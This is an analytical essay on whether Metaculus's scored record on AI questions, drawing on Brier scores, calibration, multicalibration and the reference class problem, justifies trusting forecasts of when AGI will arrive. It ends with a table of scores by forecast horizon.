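# Whether a good forecasting record on AI questions makes a forecast of AGI timing reliable

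## What is a forecasting track record, and what is claimed about its limits?

A probability forecast is the probability someone assigns to an event before its outcome is known, such as a 70% chance that the US Congress passes a law on AI before the end of next year. Online platforms collect these forecasts from many people. One of them, Metaculus, has thousands of active forecasters who predict anything from geopolitics to scientific progress, and AI is among its main subjects. When the answer to a question becomes known, the platform marks the question as resolved and scores the forecasts on it. A track record is the set of scores that a forecaster or platform has earned on resolved questions.

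Many people consult forecasters to learn when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive, meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. That question is still open, so nobody has a score on it. Forecasters do have scores on other AI questions, about benchmark results, funding, laws and chips. In 2023, while defending the platform's record on AI, three members of Metaculus's staff conceded that a good record on such questions is not a safe basis for believing a forecast about AGI.

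### Scoring a forecast

The usual score for a yes-or-no question comes from meteorology. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed squaring the gap between the forecast and what happened. In today's form the Brier score of a single forecast is

(p − y)²

where p is the probability the forecaster gave and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Suppose someone gives 80% to an event that happens, then 30% and 60% to two events that do not. The three scores are 0.04, 0.09 and 0.36, and the average is about 0.16. A forecaster who knew every answer in advance would score 0, and one who always said 50% would score exactly 0.25, which is why 0.25 serves as the mark of knowing nothing. It is possible to do worse. Picking probabilities at random gives 0.33 on average, as Metaculus points out.

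There is a reason for the square. If a forecaster believes that an event has probability q but announces p, the score she should expect is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The term (p − q)² is zero when she announces what she believes, and her announcement does not affect q(1 − q), so honesty gives her the best expected score. Statisticians call a rule with this property strictly proper, and *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) reviews such rules. The remaining term, q(1 − q), reflects the difficulty of the question. It is 0.09 for an event with a 90% chance and 0.21 for one with a 70% chance, so even a forecaster with perfect judgement will have a mediocre average if most of her questions are close to coin flips.

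Comparing a forecaster's score with the 0.25 from always saying 50% can also overstate their skill, because beating 0.25 may show only that they know how often the answer to this sort of question is no. In Brier's worked example, it rained on three occasions out of ten. Someone who could not tell a wet day from a dry one, but said 30% every time, would have scored 0.21. The actual forecasts scored about 0.10. (Brier's original formula gives values twice as large as today's, so these figures are halved.)

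Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance will happen. A single forecast is not enough to measure this. Brier checked 85 rain forecasts and found that when the forecasters said 80% or more, it rained only half the time. Good calibration is also not enough to make forecasts useful. Someone who gives the local average chance of rain every morning is well calibrated, but their forecasts don't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella.

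Many AI questions ask for a number or a date, and forecasts on these can be scored with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). A forecaster who spreads probability over possible dates implies a probability that the event will happen by each date, such as 2028, 2029 or 2030. The CRPS adds up the Brier scores of these implied yes-or-no forecasts. In its 2023 analysis, Metaculus rescaled the range of every question to run from 0 to 1 before scoring, which turns the sum into an average that can be compared with a Brier score. The baseline for a forecaster who knows nothing is a flat spread of probability over the permitted range.

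According to Waghmare and Ziegel, Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily. They also note that two proper scoring rules can rank the same imperfect forecasters differently, however many questions there are, so who has the better record depends partly on the rule. Whichever rule is used, one question is too few to judge a forecaster. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* warns that scores on individual questions are "not very informative" and that only totals over many questions are of interest. A sound forecast of 80% will still look wrong one time in five, which is a problem because decisions often depend on one question.

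### Questions on which decisions turn

A question is decision-relevant if its answer would change what someone should do. Few people would change their plans if they learned next year's top score on a coding benchmark. More would if they learned the date of AGI, because many plans produce results only after years of work.

Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, an essay from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, lists some of them, including completing a doctorate, founding an organisation, starting a research field and writing a book. The author allows about five years between planning a book and its having any real effect. If someone started in 2026, AGI in 2030 would arrive before the book had any real effect, while AGI in 2050 would leave time for a generation of students to read it.

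Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) considers the same problem for three dates by which AI might do all of AI research and development: the end of 2027, of 2035 and of 2045. Some work is much more valuable if the date is later, including outreach to high-school and college students, building up AI safety research in China, and backing candidates for state office, who need time to reach more powerful posts. Investing in today's leading AI companies makes most sense if the date is early, before they can be hurt by a slump or overtaken by a new rival. Researchers who can start at once have most reason to concentrate on early dates, while funders, who need time to spend large sums well, have more reason to focus on the middle one. The paper is a rough note, and it suggests that many strategies make sense across the whole range. The contrast between early and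 late dates would be much the same if the dates were 2030 and 2050.

These people need to know how much probability lies before 2030 and how much after 2040, rather than the exact year, and they can't get that from a median date alone. Forethought gives the example of Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster known for expecting AGI early. His median for AI at least as good as top experts at nearly all cognitive tasks is 2030, but his 80% interval runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. A forecast of AGI timing used for planning therefore has to get the spread right as well as the median.

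### The Metaculus argument of 2023

In May 2023, Metaculus published *Exploring Metaculus's AI Track Record* (Metaculus, 2023) in reply to a claim that its yes-or-no forecasts on AI were "near chance". The claim rested on a Brier score of 0.237. Grilo (2023) gives the same score in *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* and interprets it as performance "close to randomly". Peter Mühlbacher, Peter Scoblic and Will Aldred of Metaculus objected that the score came from a small subset of the questions. They scored a larger set, 64 yes-or-no questions and 88 with numerical or date answers, and reported that the platform beat simple baselines on both types.

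To get so many questions they pooled everything in the site's AI categories, which they sort into eight kinds:

- AI capabilities, such as the development of weak general AI
- finance, such as funding for AI labs
- legislation on AI
- the strategies of companies and other organisations
- the popularity of research fields
- the adoption of AI in society
- politics, such as export bans
- technical questions about the hardware that AI requires

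They say some of these are more closely tied to AGI timelines than others. A short passage on limitations follows, with a four-sentence argument that has several steps.

The argument begins with drivers, which are causes that affect the answers to many AI questions at once. Its example is hardware access, meaning how much computing hardware AI developers can obtain given chip supply, price, electricity and export rules. A forecaster who is badly wrong about a driver can also be wrong about AGI because of it. For instance, someone who expects plentiful chips will tend to forecast AGI too early if there is a shortage.

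The paper adds that accurate knowledge of these matters is necessary for reliable forecasts "in all but the very long term", but it does not explain the exception. Presumably the reason is that a chip shortage would delay AGI by some years, which could ruin a forecast for 2030 but would hardly affect one about whether AGI exists by 2150.

They add that such knowledge "might not be sufficient". A forecaster could correctly foresee chip supply, budgets and laws and still not know how much computation AGI takes, or whether it depends on a discovery nobody has made. They therefore conclude that a good record over the whole pool "doesn't guarantee that predictions on any specific AI question will be accurate".

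This conclusion is introduced with "in other words", but it is about scores, and the passage before it is about a forecaster's knowledge of drivers. A good score over eight kinds of question need not show that knowledge. A forecaster might do well on company strategy and the popularity of research fields, misjudge the supply of chips, and still have a respectable average. The inference from the record to AGI timing can therefore fail at two steps, because a good score may not reflect knowledge of the drivers, and that knowledge may not produce an accurate date. Mühlbacher and his colleagues argue only for the second failure, though their list of question kinds makes the first easy to believe.

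Taken literally, the conclusion is also very modest, because no record guarantees any forecast, and people who cite a record can accept that. A decision-maker needs to know how far a good record should raise confidence in an AGI forecast, and the 2023 passage gives no figure for this. Its claim about necessity also gives some support to those who trust the record. If a reliable AGI forecast requires sound beliefs about hardware and the other drivers, then a good score on questions about those drivers removes one way for the forecast to go wrong, and a bad score would be a serious warning.

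That would require scores on the driver questions alone, which raises the problem of choosing a reference class, the set of past questions similar enough to a new one for their results to count as evidence about it. Metaculus leaves the best choice open and calls the pooled record "the best option we have" for now. Pooling is understandable because the 152 questions average only nineteen for each of the eight kinds, which is little evidence for judging anyone. Grilo advises readers to check the platform's results on similar past questions, which is sensible where such questions exist, but they mostly don't for forecasts about the coming decades. When a reader asked him about risks over that span, he replied that Metaculus had only eight questions on which anyone could score a forecast made five years before resolution.

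### Trusting a platform and trusting a person

People who appeal to a track record make one of two inferences, often without noticing which. Some reason from a platform's average to its forecast on one question, for example that Metaculus's date for AGI is probably about right because Metaculus has done well on AI questions overall. Others reason from a person's better score to that person's opinion, for example that we should believe Ann over Bob about AGI because she has beaten him on resolved questions. The Metaculus concession is about the platform's average, so it leaves open whether Ann is a better guide than Bob.

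Choosing the better forecaster doesn't guarantee an accurate forecast. Suppose that Ann's date for AGI turns out to be fifteen years off and Bob's twenty. Anyone who preferred Ann's date chose correctly, but anyone who needed the date to within five years was still badly misled. Conversely, a crowd's median may be close to the truth even if past scores didn't show which members would come closest, because individual errors can cancel out. Metaculus notes that its Community Prediction, a median of users' forecasts that gives more weight to recent ones, is better than most of the forecasters who contribute to it.

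The scenario *AI 2027*, an account of how AI might develop over a few years, was introduced with its forecasters' credentials. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* recommends Kokotajlo, who founded the project behind it, because an earlier essay of his predictions reads in hindsight like a "basically reasonable history" of the years that followed. It describes his colleague Eli Lifland as a superforecaster, someone selected for high accuracy in past forecasting tournaments, who ranks first on a forecasting platform run by the research organisation RAND. Lifland's rank is a track record in the strict sense, whereas Kokotajlo's essay is a single long forecast that a sympathetic reader judged informally. Either may be a good reason to listen to these two before other people, but it is a separate question how accurately even the best available forecaster can predict the date of AGI.

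The Metaculus Prediction, a well-known platform forecast, depends on both inferences. It gives more weight to users with better past scores, then pushes the result towards 0 or 100% to correct for people's usual biases. In the 2023 analysis, it did better than the Community Prediction on yes-or-no AI questions but slightly worse on questions answered with a number or date, which include questions about AGI timing. Relying on such a forecast for AGI assumes that the people who scored well on past questions are the right ones to follow on this one, and that following them gets close enough to the date to be useful.

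## How accurate have Metaculus forecasts on AI questions been, and on which kinds?

Metaculus forecasts on AI questions have been more accurate than simple guessing, but by a smaller margin than forecasts across the whole site. The margin depends on which questions one includes, how one defines a simple guess, and whether one scores the Community Prediction or the Metaculus Prediction. Most of the detailed evidence dates from 2021 to 2023.

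### The claim of near-chance accuracy

Metaculus's first scores on AI questions were encouraging. From December 2018 to December 2019, it ran a tournament with the AI Index, a project that tracks the state of AI, on 100 questions meant to be useful to policymakers. *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) summarizes a talk in which Ben Goldhaber of Metaculus reported an average Brier score of 0.146, well below the 0.25 earned by answering 50% to every yes-or-no question. But many of the questions were still open. Those that resolve first usually have the nearest dates, which leave less time for surprises, so the early score probably overstated the forecasts' accuracy.

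In July 2021 the forecaster Charles Dillon examined 64 resolved AI questions of various types to see whether forecasters' errors leaned in one direction. A Brier score can't show this, because someone who always expects AI to advance too fast can have the same score as someone who errs equally often in both directions. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on risks from AI, describes his result as weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters expected more progress than occurred. Stronger evidence is hard to get from so few questions. A slow year for AI research can delay many milestones at once, so a run of forecasts that were too high may reflect that one year rather than a lasting bias. In 2023, Metaculus noted that too few questions had resolved since his analysis to tell whether Dillon's conclusions had changed.

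The "near chance" claim was based on the Community Prediction's score of 0.237 in one category, "artificial intelligence". In March 2023, *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* compared this with 0.126 for all questions on the site. A score of 0.237 is only about 5% better than always saying 50%, while 0.126 is about 50% better. The Metaculus Prediction scored much better than the Community Prediction in the same category, at 0.168, although the two were almost equal across the whole site, at 0.120 and 0.126. So "near chance" was a fair description of one way of combining users' forecasts on one set of AI questions, but not of Metaculus's AI forecasts in general. Grilo also warned that other categories contained AI questions.

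He also compared the Community Prediction with a constant forecast of 36.5%, the share of yes-or-no questions in that category that turned out yes. The constant forecast would have scored 0.232, slightly better than the Community Prediction. This is a demanding test, because nobody could have known the exact share in advance, but it suggests that the Community Prediction did little to distinguish events that would happen from those that would not.

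Less than three weeks later, Grilo (2023), in *Metaculus’ predictions are much better than low-information priors*, pooled the AI categories and used a fairer rival. This was Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance of a yes from earlier questions in the same categories:

(1 + number resolved yes) / (2 + number resolved)

If three of eight earlier questions had turned out yes, the rule would give the next one 4/10, or 40%. The rule uses only information that was available when the question opened. The Brier scores below are averages over each question's lifetime. The rule's scores cover somewhat fewer questions than the others; for AI, they cover 56 of the 64 questions.

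| Category | Questions | Laplace's rule | Community Prediction | Metaculus Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI and Machine Learning | 45 | 0.248 | 0.210 | 0.166 |
| Artificial intelligence | 46 | 0.271 | 0.234 | 0.175 |
| AI ambiguity series | 7 | 0.144 | 0.203 | 0.051 |
| AI Milestones | 7 | 0.200 | 0.219 | 0.091 |
| Any AI category | 64 | 0.248 | 0.210 | 0.160 |
| All questions on the site | 1,735 | 0.247 | 0.127 | 0.122 |

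Across all the AI questions, both Metaculus forecasts beat the rule. The rule beat the Community Prediction in the two smallest categories, though seven questions are too few to conclude much. The Community Prediction improves on the rule by nearly half across the whole site, but by only about 15% on AI questions. The rule does about equally badly on both, so a less helpful base rate does not by itself explain the weaker AI scores.

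Grilo converted the scores into probabilities to make them easier to picture. A forecaster would score 0.210 by giving 54.2% to every event that happened and 45.8% to every event that did not. For the Metaculus Prediction, the equivalent probabilities are 60% and 40%. Grilo doubts that moving from 50% to 54.2% would usually change a decision. The real forecasts were often much further from 50% than these equivalents, which improved the scores on some questions and worsened them on others.

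### Metaculus's reply

In its reply, Metaculus reported scores for 64 yes-or-no questions, with 10,497 forecasts from 2,052 users. The Community Prediction scored 0.207, close to Grilo's figure of 0.210. The Metaculus Prediction scored 0.182, which is worse than the 0.160 Grilo found for the same number of questions, and neither analysis explains the gap. The Metaculus Prediction was therefore 27% better than always saying 50% by Metaculus's figure, and 36% better by Grilo's.

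This was a good answer to the charge of near-chance accuracy, but the AI forecasts' Brier score of 0.207 was still far worse than the site-wide 0.126. The staff suspect that AI questions are intrinsically harder. They may be right, but Brier scores alone can't show whether the questions were harder or the forecasts were poorer.

They ran a simulation to see what score to expect on questions of this difficulty. They treated the average Community Prediction on each of the 64 questions as the true chance of a yes, drew random outcomes, and scored the forecasts against them, repeating this many times. The Community Prediction is perfectly calibrated under this assumption, yet it scored worse than the actual 0.207 in nearly a quarter of the runs. The actual score was therefore a little worse than expected from a perfectly calibrated forecaster, but not by enough to give good reason to reject the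 idea that the forecasts were well calibrated.

The score is also not good evidence that the forecasts were well calibrated, because a poorly calibrated forecaster could easily get the same score. Suppose a forecaster always says either 30% or 70%. If she is perfectly calibrated, her expected Brier score is 0.21. If her 70% events happen only 65% of the time, and her 30% events happen 35% of the time, it is 0.23. But over 64 independent questions, luck typically moves the average up or down by about 0.02, so the score would not reveal the fault. AI questions are not fully independent, so luck can move the average even more. The staff did check calibration directly. They drew ranges that should contain the true frequency of yes answers half the time, and about half of them did. They said they were not claiming perfect calibration.

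They argued less carefully that nobody can conclude the forecasts were near chance if the data cannot rule out perfect calibration. As they explain, a perfectly calibrated forecaster can still score near 0.25 if the questions are close to coin flips. The comparison with guessing is a better argument. Someone who gave 30% or 70% at random to 64 independent coin flips should expect a score of 0.29, and would score 0.207 or lower less than one time in a thousand.

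The results looked stronger on the 88 questions answered with a number or date, which drew 13,683 predictions from 1,114 users. The Community Prediction had a CRPS of 0.096 and the Metaculus Prediction 0.103, compared with 0.172 for a flat spread of probability. These are improvements of 44% and 40%, while the improvements on the yes-or-no questions were 17% and 27%. When the staff resampled the questions to check how much the result could vary by chance, the forecasts did as badly as the flat spread less than 0.1% of the time.

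However, a flat spread is easy to beat. Suppose the best score on a benchmark is 60% and a question asks for the best score a year from now, with answers allowed from 0 to 100%. A flat spread gives a 60% chance that the best score will be lower than it is now, which can't happen. Anyone who knows the current best score will beat the flat spread, even with no idea how fast AI is improving.

CRPS also gives a fairly small penalty for overconfidence. In the discussion below the reply, a staff member acknowledged that the Community Prediction had been overconfident on the numerical and date questions where it did worst. The Metaculus Prediction made this worse by pushing forecasts towards the extremes, and it trailed the Community Prediction by more on the logarithmic score than on CRPS. A forecast of AGI timing with the same fault would give too little probability to early and late arrival.

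Metaculus was judging its own record in response to criticism of its main product. When a reader pointed out this conflict of interest and asked for the data and analysis, the staff member referred him to the site's public interface for the data and offered to send the code, which was not yet public. It is somewhat reassuring that the staff counted every question in the AI categories instead of choosing among them, and that Grilo, working separately, got nearly the same score for the Community Prediction. However, Grilo took his scores from Metaculus's own track-record page, so his result checks the choice of questions more than the scoring. The conflict of interest matters most for the choice of baselines, and the two in the reply, always saying 50% and spreading probability evenly, are about as weak as a baseline can be.

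### Opposite errors on different kinds of question

The 2023 analysis by Open Philanthropy shows whether Metaculus did better on some subjects within AI than on others and in which direction it erred, which neither Grilo's scores nor the staff's reply shows. The foundation had commissioned 111 questions for a tournament on AI progress, which offered forecasters prize money. The questions had time horizons from six months to more than six years, and 69 had resolved unambiguously by June 2023. The author was not speaking for the foundation and cautioned that nobody else had thoroughly checked the results. The main scores are for the Metaculus Prediction when each question closed to new forecasts.

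The average logarithmic score was 0.701, compared with 2.17 for all resolved questions of the same type on the site. Higher scores are better, and a flat spread of probability scores zero. If the logarithms are natural ones, the forecasts typically put about twice as much probability density on the true answer as a flat spread would, compared with nearly nine times as much for the site as a whole. About 70% of the forecasts beat the flat spread. The comparison with the site may be somewhat unfair, because some tournament questions closed a year or more before anyone knew the answer, and questions that close just before the answer arrives are much easier. Still, the result was not strong, even with prize money on offer. The author suggests that the questions may have been harder or attracted less effort.

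To check for bias, the author found the percentile of the forecast at which each true answer fell. An answer at the 90th percentile means forecasters had given a 90% chance that the answer would be lower. The author reversed the scale for questions on which a lower number meant faster progress, so that a high percentile always meant AI had moved faster than expected. If forecasts are unbiased, the answers should be spread evenly over the percentiles. A statistical test detected no departure from an even spread across all 69 questions.

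The picture changed when the author separated the questions into four kinds:

- **Benchmarks**, such as the best results on language and image tests: forecasters underestimated progress.
- **Compute**, such as the performance of the best graphics processor per dollar: they overestimated it.
- **Research papers**, such as the number of new preprints in a branch of machine learning: they overestimated it.
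- **Economic indicators**, such as the market value of technology companies: they overestimated it slightly, but this could easily be chance.

The forecasts therefore showed no overall bias because opposite errors cancelled out, which makes the pooled result misleading about benchmark questions in particular. The difference between benchmark questions and the other three kinds is unlikely to be luck. In a regression, each of the three differed from benchmarks with a p-value below 0.01, though another test showed a small overlap between benchmark and economic questions.

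The author suggests that these results may show AI improving quickly on well-defined tests while its effects on the wider world did not keep up, but gives several reasons to doubt this reading. Some of the compute questions used the TOP500, a list of the world's most powerful supercomputers. Most of those machines run numerical simulations rather than train AI systems, and some of the top performers have no graphics processors, so a forecast that was too high for the TOP500 is poor evidence about the supply of AI hardware. The number of preprints over six months can depend more on conference deadlines than on growth in research. Most of the questions also came due before, or very soon after, the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, so the results mostly reflect an earlier period of AI.

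The benchmark result is the most useful, because a benchmark score at least measures something AI systems can do. It also shows a bias in the opposite direction from the one Dillon found in 2021. Both results could be true, since his questions were different and mostly older, and neither shows that Metaculus forecasts generally overestimate or underestimate the speed of AI progress. To correct a Metaculus forecast for past bias, someone would first have to decide which kind of question it most resembled.

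The biggest misses were on compute, economic indicators and benchmarks for text and images, and the author found no common cause. Forecasters who expected too much progress were also far too confident. When a forecast was too high, the answer fell below the forecast's 10th percentile more often than between the 10th and the 50th. If the forecasts were well calibrated, four times as many answers should fall between the 10th and 50th percentiles as below the 10th.

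The analysis found no loss of accuracy as the gap between a question's closing and its resolution grew. This is mildly good news for long-range forecasting, but the test was weak. It mostly compared gaps of less than a year with gaps of about two years, and the longest questions were still open. The 95% interval for the effect ran from −0.002 to 0.002, presumably per day. A loss of 0.002 a day would come to about 0.7 over a year, as large as the average score, so the data are compatible with no decline or a steep one. Grilo's scores by horizon for Metaculus's yes-or-no AI questions rest on even less data. Accuracy also did not improve with the number of forecasters, but every question had between 25 and 100 of them, and adding people to a crowd that size may make little difference.

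Forecasters did better in an earlier tournament, in late 2019 and early 2020, when a mixture of top Metaculus forecasters and AI safety experts answered questions about AI on a separate part of the site. By the time of the analysis, 34 of those questions had resolved, and the 11 with numerical or date answers had an average logarithmic score of 1.766. The forecasts showed no sign of bias, and on the yes-or-no questions the group seemed, if anything, slightly underconfident. The better results may have been due to better forecasters, easier questions or, with only 11 numerical or date questions, luck.

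### The record since 2023

The benchmark error did not show up clearly in a smaller test. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023), a professor at Berkeley, checked forecasts of the best AI scores by 30 June 2023 on MATH, which consists of competition mathematics problems, and MMLU, which consists of multiple-choice exams. His own forecasts from July 2022 were slightly too high for MATH, where the best system reached 69.6%, and somewhat too low for MMLU. Metaculus forecasts from the same day were similar but a little higher, and he judged them slightly better than his own. Forecasters on Hypermind, another platform, did worse overall, and the MMLU result was far outside their predicted range. The Metaculus forecasters had some warning by then, because a different group had badly underestimated progress on the same benchmarks a year earlier.

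Steinhardt also ranked Metaculus above the AI experts and superforecasters from another tournament. Those groups had predicted scores for 2024, which were not yet known, so he judged them partly by Metaculus's newer forecasts for the same year. His ranking is therefore weak evidence that Metaculus was more accurate than they were. The comparison with Hypermind is sounder, but it covers only two questions. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, forecasts from a later survey of 421 people were close on most of the survey's AI benchmarks for 2025, but these were not Metaculus forecasts.

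Nobody appears to have published a full update of Metaculus's AI record since 2023, with separate scores for benchmarks, hardware and other kinds of question. The closest substitute comes from a study of whether language models influence human forecasters. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) collected 568 yes-or-no questions on all subjects that resolved from 2019 to 2025 and had at least 20 forecasters each. The Community Prediction scored 0.084 on them. This is better than the 0.126 that Grilo reported for the whole site, but it does not prove that the forecasters have improved. The two sets of questions differ, and a score can look much better if it uses forecasts made late in the period a question is open instead of an average over the whole period.

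Spiro also measured whether forecasts on technology questions, a category that includes more than AI, leaned towards yes or no. On 16 questions that resolved before November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, forecasters gave yes an average of 25 percentage points too much probability. On eight that resolved afterwards, they gave it about 8 points too little. Eight questions are too few to show that forecasters went from expecting too much of technology to expecting too little. If just one of them had resolved no instead of yes, the average would have moved by 12.5 points, enough to reverse its sign. The earlier lean is more robust, since four of the 16 questions would have had to resolve differently to remove it. It fits Dillon's finding, but it is weak evidence about AI in particular and no evidence about how Metaculus forecasts AI now.

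Recent descriptions of Metaculus are more favourable than this evidence supports for AI questions. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) say the Community Prediction is strongly calibrated on resolved questions. They cite Metaculus for this, and the claim covers questions on every subject. Metaculus's own research has turned to how well AI systems forecast. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), its synthesis of 11 analyses, reports that teams of its best human forecasters beat teams of the best AI systems in four quarterly comparisons, and that individual AI systems are now close to the Community Prediction. Those comparisons also mix many subjects, so they give no reason to revise the 2023 scores on AI questions.

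## Why can a good average go with a bad forecast on one question?

A forecaster can earn a good average while doing badly on one kind of question, because her results on the other questions outweigh it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she answers 90 questions with an average Brier score of 0.12 and another 10 with an average of 0.40. Her overall average is

0.9 × 0.12 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.148

This is far better than the 0.25 she would have scored by always saying 50%. But on the ten questions she forecast badly, she would have done much better by saying 50%. Someone who sees only the 0.148 can't tell that she did badly on those ten, or whether the question they care about is like them.

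Metaculus's scores vary widely by subject. In the results table of *Exploring Metaculus community predictions*, the average Brier score of a category ranges from 0.037 at the 5th percentile to 0.300 at the 95th, though the post's summary gives the latter as 0.450. Some of this spread must be luck, since the average category had only about 27 resolved questions, but the site-wide average is still a poor guide to some categories.

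The forecaster with the better average can also be the worse one to ask about a particular question. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) imagine 50 questions that are coin flips and 50 about rare events, each with a 5% chance. Suppose Ann foresees the rare events perfectly but knows nothing about the coin flips. Her average Brier score is 0.125. Bob knows only the base rate of the rare events, but some insight into the coin flips lowers his score on them from 0.25 to 0.15. His average is about 0.10, so he has the better record, but Ann is the better person to ask about a rare event. Rare events contribute so little to the Brier score that even perfect knowledge of them barely improves it.

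### Calibration in the pool and in its parts

Calibration has the same weakness. Suppose a forecaster gives 70% to every question in a set, half of them about laws and half about benchmarks, and the events happen in 90% of the law questions and 50% of the benchmark questions. Over the whole set, 70% of the events happen, so she is perfectly calibrated, yet her forecasts are 20 percentage points too low on laws and 20 points too high on benchmarks.

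Her expected Brier score is 0.13 on laws and 0.29 on benchmarks, which averages to 0.21. A well-calibrated forecaster who says 70% has the same expected score, so the problem doesn't show up in the pooled figures. But on benchmarks she does worse than someone who always says 50%. Open Philanthropy found opposite biases in its AI Progress tournament that cancelled out in the same way.

A better calibrated forecaster may be less useful than a worse calibrated one. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a conclave of 100 cardinals, with one question about each cardinal's chance of becoming pope. A forecaster who gives each of them 1% is perfectly calibrated, because exactly one in a hundred is elected. A second forecaster gives 10% to each of five favourites and about 0.5% to everyone else. One of the five wins, which is 20% of them rather than the 10% she forecast, so her calibration is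 worse. But her Brier score is slightly better (0.0085 against 0.0099), and her forecasts are much more helpful to anyone who wants to know about a particular cardinal.

An obvious remedy is to require calibration within each group of questions as well as overall. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) developed this idea, called multicalibration, in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*. They were concerned with algorithms that make predictions about people, such as whether someone will repay a loan. A bank could use a disadvantaged community's average repayment rate as its prediction for every member. Its predictions would be calibrated for the community, but the bank would turn away members who were very likely to repay.

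The definition starts with a list of groups, which may overlap. In each group, take all the cases to which the forecaster gave the same probability v, and compare v with the average true chance of the event in those cases. The forecasts are multicalibrated if

|v − average true chance| ≤ α

for every group on the list and every value of v, where α is a small margin of error. (The formal version tolerates some failures in very small sets.) Nobody can observe true chances, so in practice one has to estimate them from how often the events happened, which takes many cases.

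The forecaster who says 70% about everything is calibrated overall but not multicalibrated, because her law questions have an average chance of 90%. Moving those forecasts up to 90% would lower her average Brier score by the square of the error times the share of questions affected, or 0.2² × 0.5 = 0.02. Moving the benchmark forecasts down to 50% would lower it by another 0.02, from 0.19 to 0.17. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues use a similar argument to show that multicalibration is always achievable for sufficiently large groups. Each correction of a sizeable error in a sizeable group lowers the Brier score by at least a fixed amount, and the score can't fall below zero, so the corrections must end.

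Calibration in every possible group, however small, would require essentially perfect predictions, which nobody can learn from a small sample. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues imagine an auditor who waits for the outcomes and then picks a group that did better than predicted. The forecaster may have been careless about that group, or its members may just have been lucky. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues therefore require calibration only in groups that are large enough and that someone could have identified in advance from the data.

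A forecaster who was multicalibrated over hardware, laws, company strategy and benchmarks could still be badly wrong about one benchmark, because multicalibration applies to large groups of questions, and errors can cancel within a group as well as between groups. For example, she might give 70% to each of twenty benchmark questions when the true chance is 95% for ten of them and 45% for the other ten. Splitting the group again would expose the errors if someone knew where to split it and had enough questions on each side.

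### One question in many classes

Deciding which groups to check raises the reference class problem, which the philosopher Hans Reichenbach discussed in the first half of the twentieth century. People estimate the chance of a one-off event from how often similar events have happened. But every event belongs to many classes, and the frequency can be very different in each.

*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) repeats a well-known puzzle about a rodeo where 99% of the crowd got in without paying. Among the former Boy Scouts in the crowd, 10% didn't pay, and among the Canadians, one third didn't. Alfred is the only Canadian former Boy Scout there. To estimate the chance that he didn't pay, we have to treat him as a member of the crowd, a Scout or a Canadian, and we can't tell from the figures which to choose.

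The same problem arises with Metaculus questions. In Grilo's figures, the Metaculus Prediction had an average Brier score of 0.122 for all questions on the site, 0.160 for questions in any AI category and 0.091 for questions in the category AI Milestones. A yes-or-no question about whether an AI system will reach some milestone by a given year belongs to all three classes. Lower scores are better, so the average for all AI categories suggests that the Metaculus Prediction will do worse on this question than on the site as a whole, while the average for AI Milestones suggests that it will do better. AI Milestones is the closest match, but it had only seven questions.

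Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the reference class problem affects other accounts of probability as well as the view that probabilities are frequencies. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) applies this to degrees of belief, like the ones Metaculus forecasts express. Anyone who wants their degrees of belief to be reasonable still has to decide which facts about the world should constrain them. Even if the problem applied only to frequencies, it would affect anyone who cites a track record, because a track record summarizes how often and how badly past forecasts missed.

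Knowing what causes what can help in choosing a class of questions. For example, someone might argue that questions about chips are the best guide to a forecaster's accuracy on AGI because chips largely determine how fast AI improves. This may be right, but it is a theory about AGI, and Roth and Tolbert point out that such theories need testing against data too. Testing this one would require data on how forecasters who did well on chip questions later did on questions like AGI.

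Roth and Tolbert are more optimistic about cases where someone makes a very large number of predictions. Suppose two models predict which patients will return to hospital, and both have passed every test so far but often disagree. Among patients to whom one model gives a clearly higher chance than the other, the share who return can't match both models' predictions. At least one model is therefore wrong about these patients, and the data can be used to correct it. Repeating this brings the models closer together and makes them more accurate. In an example where the models already have a Brier score of 0.1 or better, Roth and Tolbert estimate that this takes roughly 34,000 cases, after which the models should agree to within 5 percentage points on 95% of patients.

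Metaculus's 2023 analysis covered 64 yes-or-no questions about AI. As Roth and Tolbert say, the method doesn't work at all with only one question. If one forecaster gives AGI a 30% chance of arriving by 2035 and another gives it 60%, either outcome is compatible with both forecasts.

### Similar questions and enough questions

Roth and Tolbert use an example from life insurance to explain why a closer match usually means a smaller sample. Suppose an insurer wants to estimate the chance that a customer, Alice, will die within a year by looking at similar past customers. It can find plenty of about her age, but many of them differ from her in ways that matter, and none are identical to her in every way.

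Someone deciding how far to trust Metaculus about AGI faces the same trade-off. The closest matches would be AI questions that people forecast many years before the answer was known. Under the original post of *Exploring Metaculus community predictions*, a reader asked how forecasts made well in advance had scored, and Grilo replied with the average Brier scores in this table, which are as of March 2023.

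| Time before resolution | All questions | Metaculus Prediction | Community Prediction | AI questions | Metaculus Prediction | Community Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,710 | 0.087 | 0.092 | 46 | 0.128 | 0.198 |
| 1 month | 1,463 | 0.106 | 0.112 | 40 | 0.142 | 0.205 |
| 6 months | 777 | 0.109 | 0.127 | 21 | 0.119 | 0.240 |
| 1 year | 334 | 0.111 | 0.145 | 13 | 0.107 | 0.254 |
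| 3 years | 57 | 0.104 | 0.133 | 1 | 0.007 | 0.292 |
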